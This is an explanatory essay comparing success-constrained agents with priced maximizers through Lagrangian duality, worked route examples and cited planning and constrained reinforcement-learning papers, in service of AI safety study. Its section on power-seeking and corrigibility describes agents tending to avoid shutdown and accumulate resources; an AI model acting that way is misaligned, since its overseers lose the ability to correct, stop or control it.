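# Are success-constrained agents equivalent to maximizers, and does it matter for safety?

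## What is a success-constrained agent, and why call it a maximizer?

A success-constrained agent must reach its goal with at least a stated probability and, within that limit, keep its cost as low as it can. For example, a delivery robot might have to arrive on at least 98 percent of its trips while using as little battery as possible. The idea belongs to planning under uncertainty, a field shared by computer science and operations research. It is useful there because people who run machines often know what failure rate they can accept but have no good figure for how bad a failure is. Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a robot that must keep up a success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*,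 consider drones that fight wildfires. A crash is final and no plan can rule one out, so the operator sets the lowest acceptable probability of success.

The design also interests people who worry about advanced AI. Many fear that a system that maximizes some objective will pursue it further than anyone wanted and gather power along the way. An agent that only has to succeed often enough seems to have less reason to do either. The objection is that such an agent is a maximizer written differently. Lagrangian duality, a standard result in optimization, lets us replace the constraint with a reward, so that an agent that must succeed 98 percent of the time chooses like one that receives a fixed reward for success and maximizes reward minus cost. Some people conclude that the constraint changes nothing for safety.

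### Floors and prices

A *policy*, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet. It may leave some choices to chance, as when the agent tosses a coin to choose between two routes. The *probability of success*, P(π), is the chance that a run under that policy ends at the goal. A run fails when it enters a dead end, a state from which no policy reaches the goal. The *expected cost*, C(π), is the average cost of all runs, including failed ones. (Roche and colleagues average over successful runs only, which is a different problem.) The *success floor*, p, is the lowest probability of success that the agent's policy may have.

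With these terms the two agents look like this:

| Success-constrained agent | Priced maximizer |
|---|---|
| choose π to minimize C(π), subject to P(π) ≥ p | choose π to maximize λ·P(π) − C(π) |

The number λ is how much success is worth, in units of cost. A designer who sets a floor fixes the success rate and then finds out the cost, whereas one who sets λ finds out afterwards how often the agent succeeds. Setting λ is awkward in practice because, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) points out, no straightforward relation links such weights to the resulting performance, and tuning them can be as hard as solving the original problem.

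If the floor is set at the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve, the agent is a maximizer of success by any definition, and cost only breaks ties. Lower floors are more interesting. Dropping the cost altogether leaves a *floor-only agent*, which must meet the floor and has nothing else to optimize. Roche and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, AtLeastProb, which searches for a policy that meets the floor, stops when it finds one, and does not rank the acceptable policies.

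### Two routes to a goal

*α-MCMP* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) gives an example in which an agent can take one of two routes to a goal or give up at the start. Route *a* always reaches the goal and costs 2. Route *b* costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.95; otherwise it ends in a dead end. Giving up costs nothing and never succeeds. The floor on the agent's probability of success is 0.98.

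Route *b* alone falls short of the 0.98 floor. Route *a* alone exceeds it at a cost of 2, but the agent can meet the floor at a lower expected cost by mixing the two. If it takes *b* with probability y, it must take *a* with probability at least 0.98 − 0.95y, so the lowest expected cost is 2 × (0.98 − 0.95y) + y, or 1.96 − 0.9y. This falls as y rises, so the agent makes y as large as possible. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which caps y at 0.4. The lowest-cost plan therefore takes *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4, and its expected cost is 1.6.

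| Plan | Probability of success | Expected cost | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | no |
| Always *b* | 0.95 | 1 | no |
| *a* with 0.6, *b* with 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.6 | yes |
| *a* with 0.98, give up with 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.96 | yes |
| Always *a* | 1 | 2 | yes |

The criterion that Crispino and colleagues propose uses a *relative floor*, a fraction α of the best achievable probability of success. Here the best achievable probability is 1, so a relative floor of 0.98 and a plain floor of 0.98 are equivalent. The floor applies once, to the whole plan, before the coin lands. This is a *floor set at the start*. An agent whose coin sends it down route *b* has a 0.95 chance of success from then on, so it can fall below 0.98 at that point without violating the floor. A *floor re-imposed* at each later moment, on whatever the agent can still achieve, is a different requirement.

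Repeating the calculation for every floor between 0 and 1 gives the *cost curve*, the lowest expected cost of each probability of success. In this example, the cost rises gently from 0 to 1 as the probability of success goes from 0 to 0.95, then steeply from 1 to 2 as the probability goes from 0.95 to 1. On the steep stretch, raising the probability by 0.05 adds 1 to the cost, a rate of 20 per unit of probability. The slope of the curve at a given floor is the *shadow price*, the rate at which the cost would increase if the floor were raised slightly.

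### The argument that the constraint is only a price

For a priced maximizer with λ = 20, the mixture of routes scores 20 × 0.98 − 1.6 = 18, and no plan scores higher. The least costly plan that meets the floor is therefore also a best plan for an agent with no floor. More generally, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, if some policy meets the floor, there is a price at which the constrained optimum is also a priced optimum. Paternain and colleagues proved a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

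The priced agent is a maximizer in the textbook sense, because it maximizes expected utility. Its utility for each run is λ if the run ends at the goal and 0 otherwise, minus the run's cost. Weighting each outcome's utility by its probability gives an average of λ·P(π) − C(π). This also fits the reward hypothesis of the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, which Szepesvári's post examines. The hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal.

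The argument then extends to safety. The best-known arguments that maximizers are dangerous cover a wide range of utility functions, including ordinary ones such as a reward for success minus a cost. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, because two machines that act alike in every situation do the same harm, whether their designers specified a floor on success or a reward for it. Demanding floors make the problem worse. Because the agent can always mix two plans, the cost curve never gets flatter as success rises, so a higher floor never has a lower shadow price. At a high enough shadow price, the agent looks much like the single-minded maximizer that the floor was supposed to avoid.

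Parts of this argument have appeared in online discussions of AI safety. In a discussion of how to stop an AI from tampering with its own inputs, a commenter proposed a constrained maximizer and suggested building it with Lagrange multipliers. Another replied that the theory needed no adjustment, because one could simply set utility to zero whenever the agent violates the constraint. In a discussion of corrigibility, a commenter guessed that the best solution to any complex resource allocation problem is equivalent to a system of prices, and another sketched the duality proof, with some assumptions about demand. The comments under Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* give a more precise version of the argument for satisficers, which are agents content with a good enough result. If the agent wants its utility U to exceed some level u, we can define a new utility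 that is 1 when U exceeds u and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes its chance of getting U above u is then exactly a maximizer of the new utility.

That last equivalence is correct, but it concerns a different agent. An agent that maximizes its chance of passing a threshold would take route *a* every time, for a success probability of 1, whereas the success-constrained agent accepts 0.98. The zero-utility trick has a related gap. It works for rules that a single run can break, but a single run can't break a floor of 0.98 because it either succeeds or fails. A forum user who asked *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* similarly saw no way to put the constraint into the utility function. Someone replied that satisficers and expected-utility maximizers may be different types of thing. The duality argument deserves more serious attention because it does apply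 to a floor on a probability.

### Can an agent avoid maximizing at all?

Some people reach the same conclusion without duality. They argue that the idea of an agent that optimizes nothing is incoherent. A competent agent won't accept a series of trades that only leaves it worse off, and if its preferences are consistent in this and a few related ways, some utility function describes them. On this view, the only useful question is which function the agent maximizes.

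SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize, takes the opposite view. Its researchers doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximize, so they look for safety in constraints. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that tries to bring the expected totals of several measures within an acceptable range and never combines them into one score. The project also favors a target probability of success well below 100 percent, so that meeting the target doesn't amount to maximization.

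The project's side has a good answer to the coherence argument. Any deterministic program, even a thermostat's, "maximizes" a function that assigns 1 to whatever the program outputs and 0 to everything else. We therefore learn very little about what an agent will do next, or how dangerous it is, from finding a function that fits its behavior after the fact.

This answer doesn't refute the duality argument, though, because λ·P(π) − C(π) is a simple function with one free parameter, not one invented after the fact to fit the behavior. It is also the kind of function that the warnings about maximizers are about.

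### Power-seeking and corrigibility

*Power-seeking* means gaining resources, options or control because they help with the goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews a well-known formal argument for expecting it, by Turner and colleagues. In one example, an agent can move to a room on the left, move to a room on the right, or enter a shutdown state that leads only to itself. By their measure, the right room gives the agent more power than the left, and shutdown gives it the least. Policies that are optimal on average over many possible reward functions tend to keep options open, so they tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

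*Corrigibility* means not resisting or manipulating the people who would shut down, correct or retarget the agent. As with power, the worry is that agents with very different goals share a reason to stay on, because an agent that has been switched off can't pursue its goal.

Two arguments that maximizers are dangerous, one from self-preservation and one from power-seeking, are weaker than they sound in summary. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the self-preservation argument needs substantial extra assumptions to support a catastrophic conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does derive power as a goal that many final goals have in common, but adds that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, and in those situations the result predicts nothing. It expects better predictions where an agent has a chance at absolute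 or near-absolute power. So even if success-constrained agents were perfectly equivalent to maximizers, this would show only that they are as dangerous as maximizers, and the extent of that danger is disputed.

The comparison is still worth making. If the equivalence is complete, a designer who chose a floor for safety has gained nothing by it. If the two kinds of agent differ in a way that improves safety, a floor is an easy precaution, since it takes only a target and a decent estimate of the probability of success. Not every difference improves safety. For example, an ordinary maximizer never needs to toss a coin between routes *a* and *b*, but tossing one makes nobody safer.

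### Where the equivalence might fail

One reply is that **the equivalence holds only at optima**. Duality makes the constrained optimum one of the priced maximizer's best plans, but there may be others. At a price of 20, always taking route *b* also scores 20 × 0.95 − 1 = 18, but it breaks the floor. For this reason, Szepesvári calls using the right price to merge the rewards into one "tempting" and then "seriously flawed". *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, labels the same step "The Scalarization Fallacy". A match between best plans also doesn't settle how the two agents compare when neither finds its best plan, as is normal for real systems.

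Another is that **the price changes**. The figure of 20 depends on the two routes and the floor, so it isn't a fixed trait of the agent. If the cost of route *a* rises from 2 to 3, the shadow price doubles to 40. The success-constrained agent accepts the higher cost and still succeeds with probability 0.98, while a maximizer whose price is fixed at 20 switches to route *b* and succeeds with probability 0.95.

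The reply that matters most for safety is that **the agent stops at the floor**. A priced maximizer keeps raising its probability of success as long as the marginal cost is below λ. A success-constrained agent at its floor won't accept any extra cost to raise it further. If the main use of power is to push the probability of success from 0.98 toward 1, the floor removes the motive to seek power. But the agent is still minimizing cost, and power can reduce cost too.

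## When does a price reproduce the constrained choice?

Duality works for success floors because an agent can mix its plans. We can plot each available plan as a point, with its probability of success on the horizontal axis and its expected cost on the vertical axis. By choosing randomly between two plans, an agent can also reach any point on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a convex set, a shape without dents or holes. The cost curve is the lower edge of this set. In the two-route example from *α-MCMP*, the set is a triangle with corners at giving up (success 0, cost 0), route *b* (0.95, 1) and route *a* (1, 2).

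A success-constrained agent with a floor of 0.98 considers only the part of the triangle from 0.98 rightwards and picks the lowest point there. That point lies on the edge between *b* and *a*, at a cost of 1.6. A priced maximizer considers the whole triangle. Plans with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope λ, and lower lines have higher scores, so the maximizer picks a point on the lowest line that touches the triangle.

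The two agents can agree if a line of slope λ touches the triangle at the constrained agent's point and never passes above the cost curve. Such a line always exists because the triangle's lower edge is convex. At P = 0.98, the line is C = 20P − 18, and its slope, 20, is the shadow price.

### The zero-gap theorem

The same argument works in algebra. For any price λ of zero or more, let g(λ) be the lowest value of C(π) + λ·(p − P(π)) that any policy can achieve. The second term is a penalty when a policy falls short of the floor, and it is zero or negative when a policy meets the floor. So g(λ) can't be higher than the lowest cost of meeting the floor, which makes it a lower bound on that cost. In the two-route example, a price of 10 gives a bound of 1.3, a price of 20 gives 1.6 and a price of 30 gives 1.4. No price gives a higher bound than 20 does, and the bound at 20 equals the constrained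 agent's cost. The difference between the constrained agent's cost and the highest bound is the *duality gap*. When the gap is zero, *strong duality* holds.

The zero gap is less obvious when an agent acts over many steps. Suppose a robot must turn the same way at two junctions. One policy always turns left and another always turns right, and both always succeed. If we average the two policies junction by junction, the robot chooses each turn by coin toss and fails half the time. The averaged policy's probability of success is therefore not the average of the two policies' probabilities, so the optimization problem is not convex in the policy.

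In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain and colleagues avoid this difficulty by describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected totals are weighted sums of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies do form a convex set. Szepesvári shows how to turn averaged frequencies back into a policy by choosing each action in proportion to its frequency in that state. In the junction example, this produces a robot that always succeeds, because it tosses a coin at the first junction and repeats the same turn at the second.

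The theorem that follows requires that the rewards be bounded and that some policy strictly exceed every floor (Slater's condition). The value of the constrained optimum then equals the tightest bound obtainable from any choice of prices. For a success-constrained agent, Slater's condition means that the floor must be lower than the highest achievable probability of success.

When the agent has infinitely many plans, there may be no finite price that reproduces a floor set at the highest achievable success probability. Suppose a vehicle has a continuous speed setting and a cost curve of C = 1 − √(1 − P), which gets steeper without limit as P approaches 1. At a price of 5, the priced maximizer chooses a success probability of 0.99, and at a price of 50 it chooses 0.9999. No finite price gets it to 1, though a floor of 1 would. This can't happen in problems with finitely many states and actions,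 because the cost curve consists of finitely many straight pieces. In the two-route example, any price above 20 reproduces a floor of 1.

### Ties at the shadow price

The theorem says only that two numbers are equal. It doesn't stop route *b*, which misses the floor, from tying with the constrained agent's mixture at a price of 20. Across all prices, the priced maximizer behaves as follows:

| Price of success | Best plans | Probability of success |
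|---|---|---|
| below about 1.05 | give up | 0 |
| between about 1.05 and 20 | always *b* | 0.95 |
| exactly 20 | *a*, *b* and every mixture of them, all scoring 18 | anything from 0.95 to 1 |
| above 20 | always *a* | 1 |

No price makes 0.98 the agent's only best choice. If a cautious designer raises the price slightly above 20 to rule out *b*, the agent always takes *a*, which costs 25 percent more than the cheapest plan that meets the floor.

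Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state exactly what duality does provide. Their Proposition 1 says that the set of constrained optima is contained in the set of priced optima at the best price:

Π\* ⊆ Π(λ\*)

To prove this, let C\* be the lowest cost of meeting the floor. With no duality gap, C\* is also the lowest possible value of cost plus fine at the price λ\*. A constrained optimum costs C\* and incurs no fine, so its cost plus fine is at most C\*. It is therefore also a priced optimum.

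A priced optimum need not be a constrained optimum, as route *b* shows. It is certain to be one only if it meets the floor exactly. The priced maximizer would match the constrained agent if we told it to break ties by choosing the plan that succeeds with probability exactly 0.98. But that instruction reintroduces the floor, so the price alone hasn't replaced the constraint.

Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. She still has a reason to randomize evenly, because Bob could exploit any other strategy if he were free to change his own. Duality sets up a similar game between a planner, who wants cost plus fine to be low, and a price-setter, who wants it to be high. If the planner always takes *b*, the total is 1 + 0.03λ, which the price-setter can raise without limit. If the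 planner always takes *a*, the price-setter drops the price to zero and the total is 2. If the planner takes *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4, the total is 1.6 at every price. Once we fix the price at 20, the price-setter can no longer respond, so the planner loses the reason to choose that mixture.

### A problem where everything ties

In the two-route example, the price at least rules out giving up. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a monitoring problem in which the right prices rule out nothing. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each of the three places a third of the agent's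 time.

If we replace the two requirements with prices, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2.

- If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. That leaves at most half for the two regions together, when they need two thirds.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and higher than λ₂, the agent goes to region 1 and never leaves. The same happens in region 2 if λ₂ is the higher price.
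- If both prices are exactly 1, every step earns the same wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal.

Only the last pair of prices has the constrained solution among its best policies. Proposition 1 holds there, but only because every policy is optimal at those prices. An agent that stays in region 1 forever does as well as one that monitors properly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this a tautology that doesn't help find the right policy. Their algorithm keeps changing the prices while the agent runs.

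They also expect ties to be widespread, for a reason that Szepesvári gives too. With a fixed price, an agent faces an ordinary planning problem, which always has an optimal policy that never randomizes if there are finitely many states and actions. Constrained problems often have only randomized solutions. In those cases the best price must produce a tie, because both a deterministic policy and the randomized one are optimal at that price. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) claims more broadly that reward functions that stay the same over time can't express all goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state, a class that includes constrained problems.

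A price can still fully reproduce the constrained choice. If the floor in the two-route example were 0.95, the constrained agent would always take *b*, and any price between about 1.05 and 20 would make *b* the unique best plan. More generally, the two agents match whenever the priced optimum is unique. In the triangle, this requires the floor to be at a corner, and a designer who picks a floor for practical reasons has no particular reason to choose one there.

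One partial remedy is to change the problem slightly so that ties disappear. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds a small penalty for large actions and another term that depends on the price. Under some further assumptions, its algorithm then converges to solutions of the modified problem. These only approximately solve the original problem, and how closely they do so depends on the size of the added terms.

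### Agents that may not toss a coin

So far the agent has been free to randomize, but many designers would rather it didn't. Szepesvári mentions accountability and the difficulty of explaining a random decision. Rozada and colleagues add that random actions are often unacceptable where safety is critical. Without randomization, the achievable points no longer form a convex set, so the best plan that meets a floor can be one that isn't optimal at any price.

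Suppose an agent has three options and must commit to one:

| Option | Probability of success | Cost | Score at price 5 | Score at price 10 | Score at price 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| Sure | 1.0 | 6 | −1 | 4 | 9 |

With a floor of 0.8, the success-constrained agent takes the middle option, because the cheap one fails too often and the sure one costs more. A priced maximizer would do the same only if the price were at least 4/0.3, or about 13.3, so that the middle option is as good as the cheap one, and at most 1/0.2, or 5, so that the sure option doesn't beat the middle one. No price satisfies both conditions. At prices below 10 the maximizer takes the cheap option, which fails half the time, and at prices above 10 it takes the sure one.

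The best lower bound on the cost of meeting the floor is 4, reached at a price of 10, but the middle option costs 5, so the duality gap is 1. An agent that could randomize would close the gap by taking the cheap option with probability 0.4 and the sure option with probability 0.6. It would succeed with probability 0.8 at an expected cost of 4 and wouldn't need the middle option. The duality gap therefore depends on the ban on randomizing. If the agent does the same job every day and the floor applies to its long-run average success rate, it can get the same result without randomizing by taking the sure option on three days out of five and the cheap option on the other two.

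Banning randomization can halve an agent's score. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. In the left state the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which earns 1 toward the objective and −1 toward the constraint. In the right state it earns 1 toward both. The constraint total must average at least zero. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51, it can move about 96 percent of the time when it starts there, for an average of 0.98 toward the objective. A deterministic agent must always stay when it starts on the left, so it averages 0.49, the lowest score available to any policy. Szepesvári also proves that checking whether some deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The check is easy when randomization is allowed and there is only one constraint.

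In some environments, natural variation can replace deliberate randomization. Rozada and colleagues study problems with continuous states where no single state has a positive probability, as in a physical system with smoothly distributed noise. They show that deterministic policies can then achieve everything that randomized ones can, and that the duality gap is zero. The two-route robot could likewise measure the wind before setting out, then take *a* if the reading was in the lowest 60 percent of its usual readings and *b* otherwise. If the wind doesn't affect the routes, the robot would succeed with probability 0.98. Strong duality holds in such environments, but the ties remain, and Rozada and colleagues note that recovering the right policy from the right price can still be difficult.

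### Floors that must hold in an uncertain environment

The agents so far have known how their environment works. A designer who lacks that knowledge might want the floor to hold in every environment the agent considers possible. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that strong duality can fail under this requirement, even for agents that randomize at each step.

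Their counterexample amounts to a house with a sticky door. An agent at home can stay or try the door, which opens with some unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Whenever it gets out, it returns home on the next step. It earns 1 toward its objective for each step at home and 1 toward a constraint for each step outside, and each step counts half as much as the one before. The agent judges each total by its worst case, which is an opening probability of 0.75 for time at home and 0.25 for time outside. The door can't have both probabilities, so no single set of frequencies produces the two totals, and the convexity argument behind the zero-gap theorem fails.

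Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a required outside total of 1, but no policy has a worst-case outside total above 2/9. With an achievable requirement of 1/9, their formulas still give a gap. The best constrained policy tries the door with probability 8/17, or about 0.47, and has a worst-case home total of 1.70, while the best bound that any price gives is 1.73. At that price, always trying the door and never trying it tie for the best score, and the constrained policy scores slightly lower. At every other price, one of those two policies also beats the constrained policy. Proposition 1 no longer applies, because the constrained optimum isn't optimal at any price.

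The gap in this example is less than 2 percent, and the theorem shows only that some problems have a gap. The gap also depends on when the agent may randomize. Ma and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2024) restored strong duality by letting the agent choose at random among deterministic policies at the start. In the example, the agent could toss one fair coin at the start to decide whether it will always try the door or never try it. This strategy meets the requirement of 1/9 and gets a home total of 1.73. One toss at the start can achieve the same totals as many tosses along the way in a known environment, but not in this example.

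Ma and colleagues respond by dropping prices. When a worst-case total falls too far below its floor, their algorithm trains the policy to raise that total. Otherwise, it trains the policy to improve the objective. The resulting policy comes close to the best constrained policy, though the remaining error grows with the range of possible environments.

### Agents that only come close to the best plan

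Real agents rarely find the best plan, and two problems with the same optimum can have very different near-optimal plans. Suppose that a priced maximizer with a price of 20 settles for any plan that scores within 0.1 of the maximum. In the two-route example, it may then fail on anywhere from 0 to about 5.5 percent of its trips. A success-constrained agent that still meets its floor of 0.98 but may overspend by 0.1 fails on between 1.5 and 2 percent. The priced agent's range is wider because a plan that fails more often can still score well if it saves enough cost. However, the constrained agent needs an accurate estimate of its probability of success. If the estimate is too high, it falls below its floor without knowing.

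Paternain and colleagues bound the duality gap for approximate policies, such as those represented by a neural network. If the network can imitate any policy to within an error of ε in every state, the gap for a problem with one constraint is at most (B₀ + λB)·ε/(1 − γ). Here B₀ and B are the largest possible rewards for the objective and the constraint, γ is the factor that discounts later steps, and λ is the price for a slightly stricter floor. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 and a price of 20, the bound is 2.1, while the totals can be as high as 100. The bound is weaker at higher prices, and so for more demanding floors. It concerns the value of the optimum and doesn't guarantee that the policy an agent ends up with meets the floor.

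In one test of the method, a simulated agent had to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 percent probability. Solving the priced problem exactly at each stage made the duality gap practically vanish. With a single learning step in place of the exact solution, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned the safe route. With a very coarse representation of the map, the gap was large and the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

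### Is a near match good enough?

Someone who defends the duality argument can accept all of this and still argue that a price predicts well enough what a constrained agent will do. As Paternain and colleagues point out, floors and prices trace the same Pareto front, the set of plans that can't improve on one measure without losing on another. The constrained agent's plan is nearly optimal at nearby prices. At a price of 20.1, for example, always taking *a* scores 18.1, and the mixture that meets the 0.98 floor scores 18.098. On any single trip, the constrained robot takes either *a* or *b*, and both are best plans at a price of 20, so an observer who saw only that trip couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

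This reply is right about some predictions. By Proposition 1, anything true of every best plan at the shadow price is true of the constrained agent's plan. If both *a* and *b* crossed a public road, we could conclude from the price alone that the constrained robot would cross it. Likewise, if every best plan included a dangerous action, the constrained agent would take that action despite the floor.

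The inference fails when only some of the best plans share a feature. Suppose only route *a* crosses the road. A maximizer with a price of 20 may cross it on every trip, on none or on any fraction in between, whereas the constrained robot crosses it on 60 percent of its trips. In the monitoring problem, knowing the price doesn't help us predict where the agent will go. Even when the inference works, we need to know the price, which depends on the environment and the floor.

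## What happens when the environment or the floor changes?

The price that reproduces a constrained agent's choice depends on both the environment and the floor. In the two-route example, the cost curve is V(p) = p/0.95 for success probabilities p up to 0.95 and V(p) = 20p − 18 above that. A priced maximizer picks the p that maximizes λp − V(p), so the price λ that matches a floor is the slope of the curve at that floor. The slope is about 1.05 for floors below 0.95 and 20 for floors above it.

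Suppose a designer raises the floor from 0.94 to 0.96. The cost of meeting it rises modestly, from 0.99 to 1.2, but the shadow price jumps from 1.05 to 20. Raising the floor again to 0.99 increases the cost by half, to 1.8, while the shadow price stays at 20.

The shadow price depends just as much on the environment. If route *b* succeeds with probability q, and q is below the floor, the shadow price is the difference in cost between the routes divided by 1 − q. When *b* improves from 0.95 to 0.975, the price doubles to 40, because moving a trip from *b* to *a* now adds half as much to the success rate. When *b* improves to 0.99, it exceeds the 0.98 floor by itself and the price falls to about 1.01. The price can therefore rise and then fall as the environment steadily gets easier.

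### A fixed floor and a fixed price

Suppose we build both agents for the original routes, giving one a floor of 0.98 and the other a price of 20, and then change the routes' costs.

| Cost of *a* | Cost of *b* | Shadow price at 0.98 | Constrained agent: success, cost | Priced maximizer: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.98, 1.6 | 0.95 to 1, 1 to 2 (tie) |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 0.98, 1.3 | 1, 1.5 |
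| 4 | 1 | 60 | 0.98, 2.8 | 0.95, 1 |
| 30 | 25 | 100 | 0.98, 28 | 0, 0 |

When the cost of *a* falls, the priced maximizer chooses certain success, while the constrained agent keeps the same success rate at a lower cost. When the cost of *a* rises, the priced maximizer chooses *b*. When both routes become very costly, it gives up, because giving up scores 0 and even *b*, the better route, scores 19 − 25 = −6. The constrained agent still makes the attempt, at a cost of 28.

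A fixed price limits what the agent spends. Giving up always scores 0, so a maximizer with a price of 20 never chooses a plan with an expected cost above 20. A floor limits how much success the constrained agent seeks but not what it spends, so if the routes cost 3,000 and 2,500, it would spend 2,800.

Which agent is safer therefore depends on how the environment changes. If better technology makes success easier, a maximizer that trades success against resources at a fixed rate will push toward certainty, while the constrained agent still only has to meet its floor. If obstacles make success harder, including obstacles that people put there on purpose, the maximizer eventually gives up, but the constrained agent keeps using as many resources as its floor requires.

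### Finite and infinite penalties

Planning researchers faced a similar choice when they asked what an agent should do if every plan risks a dead end. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers two answers, one with a finite penalty for failure and one with an infinite penalty.

Their example of a finite penalty is a concert in another city, which the ticket holder remembers only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveller might miss a connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the airline. If the penalty for failure is D, the agent minimizes C + D·(1 − P), which is the same as maximizing D·P − C, so D is the value the agent places on success.

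If the penalty D applies only at dead ends, a state with some chance of reaching the goal can look worse than a state with none. Suppose D = 20 and the agent's one remaining action costs 2.1, reaches the goal a tenth of the time, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is 2.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.1, compared with 20 at a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues fix this by letting the agent quit, with penalty D, as soon as the expected cost of going on reaches D. That option is why a priced maximizer gives up in the last row of the table.

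An infinite penalty suits an ascent of Mount Everest, where failure may mean death and the climbers assign no finite cost to dying. Every plan carries some risk, so every plan has infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't rank them. The agent instead maximizes its probability of success and breaks ties by expected cost over successful runs. It would take route *a* in every row of the table.

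Kolobov and colleagues prove that the two models agree once the finite penalty, D, is high enough. In the two-route example, that threshold is the shadow price, which ranges from 10 to 100 across the table. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but this hardly matters for maximizing success, because any sufficiently large value works. On all their benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 gave plans that were optimal under both models, and the finite-penalty model was at least ten times faster to solve.

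This shortcut doesn't help a designer who wants a success rate of 0.98, because a very large price buys certainty.

### When no plan meets the floor

Suppose a storm lowers the success probability of route *a* to 0.97 and that of route *b* to 0.90, while their costs stay at 2 and 1. No plan now reaches the floor of 0.98, and the definition of a success-constrained agent doesn't cover this case, so the designer needs a fallback rule. Leaving it out can be risky because many implementations increase the weight on success whenever the agent falls below the floor. If the floor is out of reach, the weight grows without limit and the agent ends up maximizing success regardless of cost.

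Some designers choose that behavior deliberately. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) proposes a criterion that selects the lowest-cost plan among those with the highest probability of success. In the storm, this means always taking *a*. As a fallback, the criterion has the advantage of changing the agent's behavior gradually. An agent whose best chance of success slips from 0.981 to 0.979 acts almost as before. But the criterion puts no limit on cost, even when the best chance of success is poor.

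The agent could instead stop when it can't meet the floor. This makes sense when a failed attempt does damage, as with the wildfire drones that Roche and colleagues describe, which an operator might prefer to ground. The drawback is that a tiny error in the agent's estimate can switch it between full effort and none. An agent that would spend 28 to reach a success probability of 0.98 does nothing when the best it can reach is 0.979.

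Or it could ask a person, who might lower the floor, approve the attempt anyway or cancel the job. That is probably the best rule when someone is available and the decision can wait. (Whether the agent would also let that person shut it down is a separate question.)

The relative floor in α-MCMP avoids the problem, because the agent needs only a fraction of the best achievable probability, which the best plan always meets. In the storm, a relative floor of 0.98 requires a success probability of 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.951. The agent takes *a* about 72 percent of the time and *b* otherwise, at an expected cost of 1.72. But if the best achievable probability were 0.1, the agent would set out with a 0.098 chance of success. A rule that allows 90 percent of the drones to be lost doesn't protect an operator who can accept losing only 2 percent. A relative floor also rises when the agent's prospects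 improve. If a new route raises the best achievable probability from 0.90 to 1, the floor rises from 0.882 to 0.98.

A designer could limit both spending and success-seeking by capping the shadow price, but the agent would no longer be guaranteed to meet its floor. With a cap of 50, the agent minimizes C + 50·max(0, 0.98 − P), so it is penalized for falling short of the floor and gains nothing by exceeding it. It still succeeds with probability 0.98 in the first two rows of the table. In the last two, where the shadow price without a cap is above 50, it takes *b* and succeeds with probability 0.95. With a cap of 20, it would give up in the last row.

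### Prices learned in training

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, wanted to train robots to avoid jerky, wasteful movements. The usual method subtracts a fixed penalty for effort from the reward, but the right penalty differs from task to task. They instead minimized effort subject to a floor on performance and let the penalty adjust during training.

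In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk over rough ground at a target speed while using little motor power. The floor was on speed rather than probability of success, but the duality is the same. When the reward kept growing with speed, none of the four fixed penalties tested produced a slow walk. At the highest penalty the robot stood still, and at the other three it ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 meters per second.

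They also trained controllers to handle a range of target speeds up to 0.5 meters per second:

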